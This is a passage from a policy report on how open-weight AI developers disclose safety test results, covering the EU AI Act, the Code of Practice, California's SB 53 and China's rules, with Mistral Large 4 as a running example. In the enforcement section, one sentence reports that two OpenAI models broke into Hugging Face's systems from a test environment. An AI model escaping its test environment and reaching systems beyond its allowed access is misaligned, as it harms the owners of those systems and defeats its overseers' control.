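| Minimal | A general list of safeguards and of the kinds of incident the company tracks |
| Intermediate | Also measures of how well the safeguards classify content |
| Fullest | Also filter thresholds, the weights of the filtering models and safety training data |

For the most sensitive items, the paper suggests giving evaluators limited time and access in a controlled environment, where the company records what they do. Open-weight developers have fewer secrets of this kind to protect than companies with hosted models, because many of these secrets concern filters on a company's servers.

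Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine whole companies, including their training processes, decision records and staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The company and its auditors could give the full report to the board, and sometimes to a regulator, and publish a summary or redacted version. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms. The proposal covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best. AISI estimates that leading open models trail by four to seven months in hacking, which suggests that several open-weight developers would qualify.

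In its policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic promises to publish summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards, without sensitive details, when it deploys a model. Even its regular staff receive versions of the reports with the most sensitive parts removed.

Confidential review has problems of its own. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can influence the timing and scope of an assessment and what the assessors publish, usually under contracts the public never sees. An auditor paid by the company it examines also has a reason to be lenient. The researchers recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that companies not be able to shop around for a favourable auditor. Open-weight developers have an extra constraint, because a review can change the decision to release only if it finishes before the weights are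 out.

Readers also need to know that the review took place, which they could learn from the statement that McCaslin and colleagues want an independent body to publish. The statement would be most useful if it named the reviewers, described what they saw and said whether the withheld material supports the developer's conclusion, none of which would help an attacker.

### Stated reasons and suspected motives

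Explanations for limited disclosure come from companies, from anonymous employees and from outsiders guessing at motives, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Stated or suspected |
|---|---|---|
| The team was too busy | An unnamed company that declined to join the index | Stated |
| The information is valuable to competitors | Anthropic, Google and xAI | Stated |
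| Attackers could use knowledge of the training data to plant harmful material in it | Google | Stated |
| Some of the training data is copyrighted | An anonymous interviewee | Stated in confidence |
| Other scores matter more to the business | An anonymous interviewee at a start-up | Stated in confidence |
| Reporting risks could lead to lawsuits | Wan and colleagues, about AI companies in general | Suspected |
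| Regulators and investors might turn against a risky-looking model | Chang and Hsiao, about Chinese companies | Suspected |
| The company wants to keep the public uninformed | A lawyer for a group opposing xAI's lawsuit | Suspected |

Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer, said that the public knows almost nothing about what models learn from and that xAI "wants to keep it that way". Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes him on the day his organisation filed a brief against the company. He may be right, but a company with real trade secrets would behave in the same way, so we can't infer xAI's motive from the lawsuit.

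A company's stated reasons can be incomplete too. Google told Wan and colleagues why it withheld information about its training data, computing power, environmental impact, costs and distribution. None of those explanations covers risk test results, yet Google earned only one of the index's five points on risks.

Readers can test a stated reason for withholding information by checking whether it applies to the missing information. Mistral's release announcement for Large 4 gave a refusal rate but not the number of prompts behind it. Adding that number would take a few seconds and would not reveal anything about training, disclose a new failure or help an attacker. Oversight or habit is a more likely explanation for the omission than any of the four concerns.

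## What the law requires open-weight developers to publish

Some laws now limit developers' freedom to withhold safety results. The European Union's AI Act requires many developers to record how they tested a model, but those records go to a regulator, not the public. California requires publication, but only for models trained with more computing power than most open-weight developers appear to have used.

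### What the AI Act requires of every model

The Act covers "general-purpose" AI models, which can perform many different tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters takes about that many operations, so the Act covers almost every open-weight chatbot.

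Developers outside the EU have to comply too. The European Commission (2025) explains in its July guidelines that uploading a model to a public repository places it on the EU market, and that the developer, not the repository, is responsible for it.

The main duties are in Article 53. This table follows the European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

| What the developer must prepare | Who sees it | If the model is open-source |
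|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including how the developer tested the model and what it found | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Exempt |
| Information for companies that build the model into their products | Those companies | Exempt |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | No duty to publish | Required |
| A summary of the training content | The public | Required |

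The public is entitled only to the training summary, which does not cover safety tests. Test results belong in the technical documentation. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask to see that documentation.

Deployers are entitled to enough information to understand what a model can and can't do, but the items the European Commission lists are intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration instructions, and details of the training and testing data. A developer could supply all of these without giving a refusal rate.

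The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Developers of models already on the market by then, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Medium 3, have until August 2027 to comply.

Mistral's training summaries show how the duty to publish works in practice. The summary for Ministral 3 3B, a small model that Mistral released in December 2025, is marked as last updated on 31 July 2025, four months before the release. *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, lists the date as 31 July 2026. If that is right, Mistral updated the summary two days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers. AIAL gave the document section of the summary 85 for transparency and 82 for usefulness, apparently out of 100. A developer can therefore score fairly well on the only document it has to publish without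 disclosing any safety tests.

### The open-source exemption and Mistral's licence

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it free of charge. The developer must also publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The European Commission says in its guidelines that the usage information should include the model's capabilities and limitations. An exempt developer therefore has to disclose some limitations, but the guidelines don't require test results. A general remark about weak reasoning, like the one in Mistral Large 3's model card, might be enough.

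The guidelines also list licence terms that disqualify a model, including a ban on commercial use, extra conditions for products with many users, and "requirements to obtain separate commercial licences for specific use cases". Developers may still forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate.

Mistral Large 4 probably fails this test. Mistral's documentation page calls the model's licence "Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight". *Mistral Large 4: offen, europäisch, nicht vorn* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, describes it as an adapted version of the permissive MIT licence. Most companies can use, change and redistribute the model freely. But any company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate licence from Mistral for all commercial use of Large 4. This restriction looks very much like the last of the Commission's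 examples.

The same article reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies with group revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement, so K3 probably doesn't qualify either. Models under Apache 2.0 shouldn't have this problem.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. If the Commission's interpretation is correct, Mistral has to prepare technical documentation for Large 4 and information for its deployers, however much computing power the model used.

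### Systemic risk and the 10²⁵ threshold

A model loses the exemption, whatever its licence, if the Act classes it as having "systemic risk". This category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model belongs in it if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

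Developers of these models must carry out safety evaluations, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of models below this category may have to document their tests, but they have no general duty under these rules to test for serious risks.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is not among the most capable, but it can't rely on the model's safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the model poses none. Mistral could not, for example, use Large 4's 96.6% refusal rate as grounds for excluding the model from the category.

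Whether Large 4 is in the category depends on figures that Mistral did not give in its announcements. The model uses only some of its roughly one trillion parameters to process each token. Mistral AI puts the number of active parameters at 49 billion. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, counting only active parameters, Large 4 would reach the threshold at:

10²⁵ / (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

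That is within the range developers have used. The Commission's guidelines include examples of small models trained on 18 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. Training Large 4 would have taken about 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations with 18 trillion tokens, roughly half the threshold, and 1.06 × 10²⁵ with 36 trillion, just over it.

The other approach starts from the hardware. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia processors. If each of them sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, the time needed to reach the threshold would be:

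10²⁵ / (3,800 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.6 million seconds, or about 30 days

At half that speed it would take 61 days.

Training after the preview also counts toward the threshold. Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning before it released the weights. If all 3,800 processors had worked on this at the same speed, those weeks alone would have used about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than two-thirds of the threshold. The real figure was probably much lower, partly because Mistral was also serving the public preview from the same infrastructure.

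A month is not long for a company to train its largest model, so Large 4 may well have crossed the threshold. But outsiders cannot tell without the token count or the training time, and neither Mistral nor the Commission appears to have publicly confirmed whether it did. Mistral has promised a detailed technical report, which might include one of the missing figures. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would settle the question for any model on it.

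The Commission could designate Large 4 even if the model is below the threshold. KIberblick reports that Mistral has observed since the preview that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that the company plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months.

The Commission's method of counting operations leaves a gap that matters for open-weight models. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, the operations used to train the larger model do not count towards the smaller model's total. The small model could therefore gain a lot of ability while its total stays far below 10²⁵.

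### The Code of Practice and Mistral's missing framework

Developers can show they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), drafted by independent experts, commits each signatory to writing a safety framework for the company and a report on each model with systemic risk. The report covers the risks considered, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and why the company considers the model safe enough to release. The report is close to the full safety account a deployer would want, but the signatory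 sends it to the AI Office.

The signatory has to publish only a summary of each document, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Companies have a lot of room to interpret "necessary". A developer could argue that publishing a summary is always necessary for an open-weight model, since deployers have to manage the risk themselves, or that it is unnecessary because the AI Office already has a copy.

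The Code recognises that open-weight models are different. Özcan and colleagues note that it encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation, and telling downstream users about risks.

The encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign as of January 2026. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do, and the Commission expects to ask them for more information.

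At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral and 15 other companies, including Meta and Zhipu (now Z.AI), agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

Mistral does not appear to have kept this promise. It is not among the twelve companies that METR counts as having published a framework. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral provided only a framework for moderating inputs, "without further capability testing". Both sources are roughly a year old or older, and Mistral has since added an AI governance section to its legal site, so it could have published a framework there without attracting much notice.

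If Large 4 poses systemic risk, the AI Office should have both a framework and a report on the model, because Mistral signed the Code, but the public would not necessarily know that either exists.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. In September a Commission spokesman said it could use these powers "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

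Recall is much less useful for open weights than for a hosted model, because taking down the download page would not remove existing copies. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes a more promising power, which is to evaluate a model before release. But the Commission would have to know about the model in time, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

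The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 developers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some were about the safety of the most advanced models. Others were about copyright and transparency, and went particularly to companies that had not published a training summary or had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office.

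The Commission is pursuing developers who failed to publish the document the Act requires, but it has no similar basis for pursuing one who keeps a refusal rate private. By late November it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Public disclosure can help regulators as well as deployers. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. It also describes three channels for reporting suspected violations: one for the public, one for whistleblowers, and one for downstream companies that think a developer's documentation is inadequate. A deployer that can't get the information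 it is owed about Large 4 could use the third channel.

### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on publication. It applies to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

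Developers can remove trade secrets and dangerous details from what they publish. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and justify the removal, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers report serious safety incidents to a state agency, not to the public.

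SB 53 has no exemption for open-source models, but most of them fall below its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Large 4 would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach it, which would take 300 days on all 3,800 processors at the speed assumed above. It is therefore very unlikely to count as a frontier model in California. The law requires a report on each release only for frontier models, so a company that must write one for a large closed model need not write one for an open model below the threshold.

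New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. That month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the future of both laws is uncertain.

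China's main rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. Özcan and colleagues write that the measures apply to both open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that only uploads weights may fall outside them, but most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot.

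Chinese developers may have unpublished refusal rates. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, calls for a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer. Companies use these tests in the security assessment they submit to the authorities before launching a service. The results describe the whole service, including any filters, so even a published pass would reveal little about the weights alone.

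| Rules | Do they cover Large 4? | What a regulator receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, basic duties | Yes | Technical documentation, on request | Training summary |
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties, under the Code | Not publicly known | Safety framework, model report, serious incidents | Summaries of the framework and report, where necessary |
| California's SB 53 | Very unlikely | Serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | For large developers, a framework and risk assessments, with redactions |
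| China's Interim Measures | Only if someone offers it as a public service there | Security assessment | No general duty to publish safety results |

### Whether open-source models should be exempt

The EU's lawmakers justified the exemption on the grounds that open-source models support research, innovation and economic growth, and that a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and usage information is already being transparent. The exemption also spares developers such as university groups and small start-ups paperwork they could not easily handle. The exempt documents were never meant for the public, so the public loses little directly when a developer doesn't write them.

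The transparency claim is the weakest part of this case. The European Commission acknowledges that releasing a model under an open-source licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data, and gives this as the reason open-source developers must still publish a training summary. Such a release does not necessarily reveal much about safety tests either, yet the exemption covers the documentation of those tests.

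Exempting developers from writing technical documentation is different from letting them keep it private, because an exempt developer may have nothing to hand over if its model later turns out to be dangerous. The Commission can designate the model at that point, which makes the developer subject to all the duties, but people will already have the weights.

Supporters can reply that the exemption doesn't cover models that pose serious risks, since it excludes those with systemic risk. This is a good argument if 10²⁵ operations is a reasonable proxy for danger. It is less convincing for small models trained on the outputs of large ones, or for models that become dangerous after someone modifies them.

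The Act requires little documentation of modified models. Someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, which the Commission takes to mean using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, reaching that threshold would take about ten days on Mistral's 3,800 processors. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power, so people who upload "uncensored" versions of open models will almost never have to document them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan et al.) reports that thousands of these versions are available on Hugging Face.

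One proposal is a tiered system in which more capable open models would have to meet stricter conditions before release. The AI Act has two tiers, but its upper tier does not require developers to get approval before publishing weights. A fairly modest change would be to keep the exemption for small models and require every developer above a moderate threshold to document its safety tests, or to state briefly that it ran none.

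### How a developer can comply and publish little

The public might see the same training summary, model card and 96.6% figure for Large 4 whether or not Mistral had tested the model for serious risks. If the model is above the threshold and Mistral has fully complied with the Act and the Code, it has tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, modified the weights to see how quickly the safeguards fail, and sent the AI Office a detailed report. If the model is below the threshold, Mistral may have run none of these tests.

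The AI Office could tell the two cases apart, but it can't simply publish what it knows, because Article 78 requires it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. That is reasonable for dangerous details, but less obviously so for a refusal rate. Reporting to a regulator can still make a model safer, because the AI Office can ask questions and order changes. But a hospital or bank that downloads the weights can't use a report it hasn't seen, and outside researchers can't point out mistakes in it.

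The Act doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own results. A developer that has already written a report for the AI Office could release a version without the trade secrets and dangerous details, with little work beyond editing.
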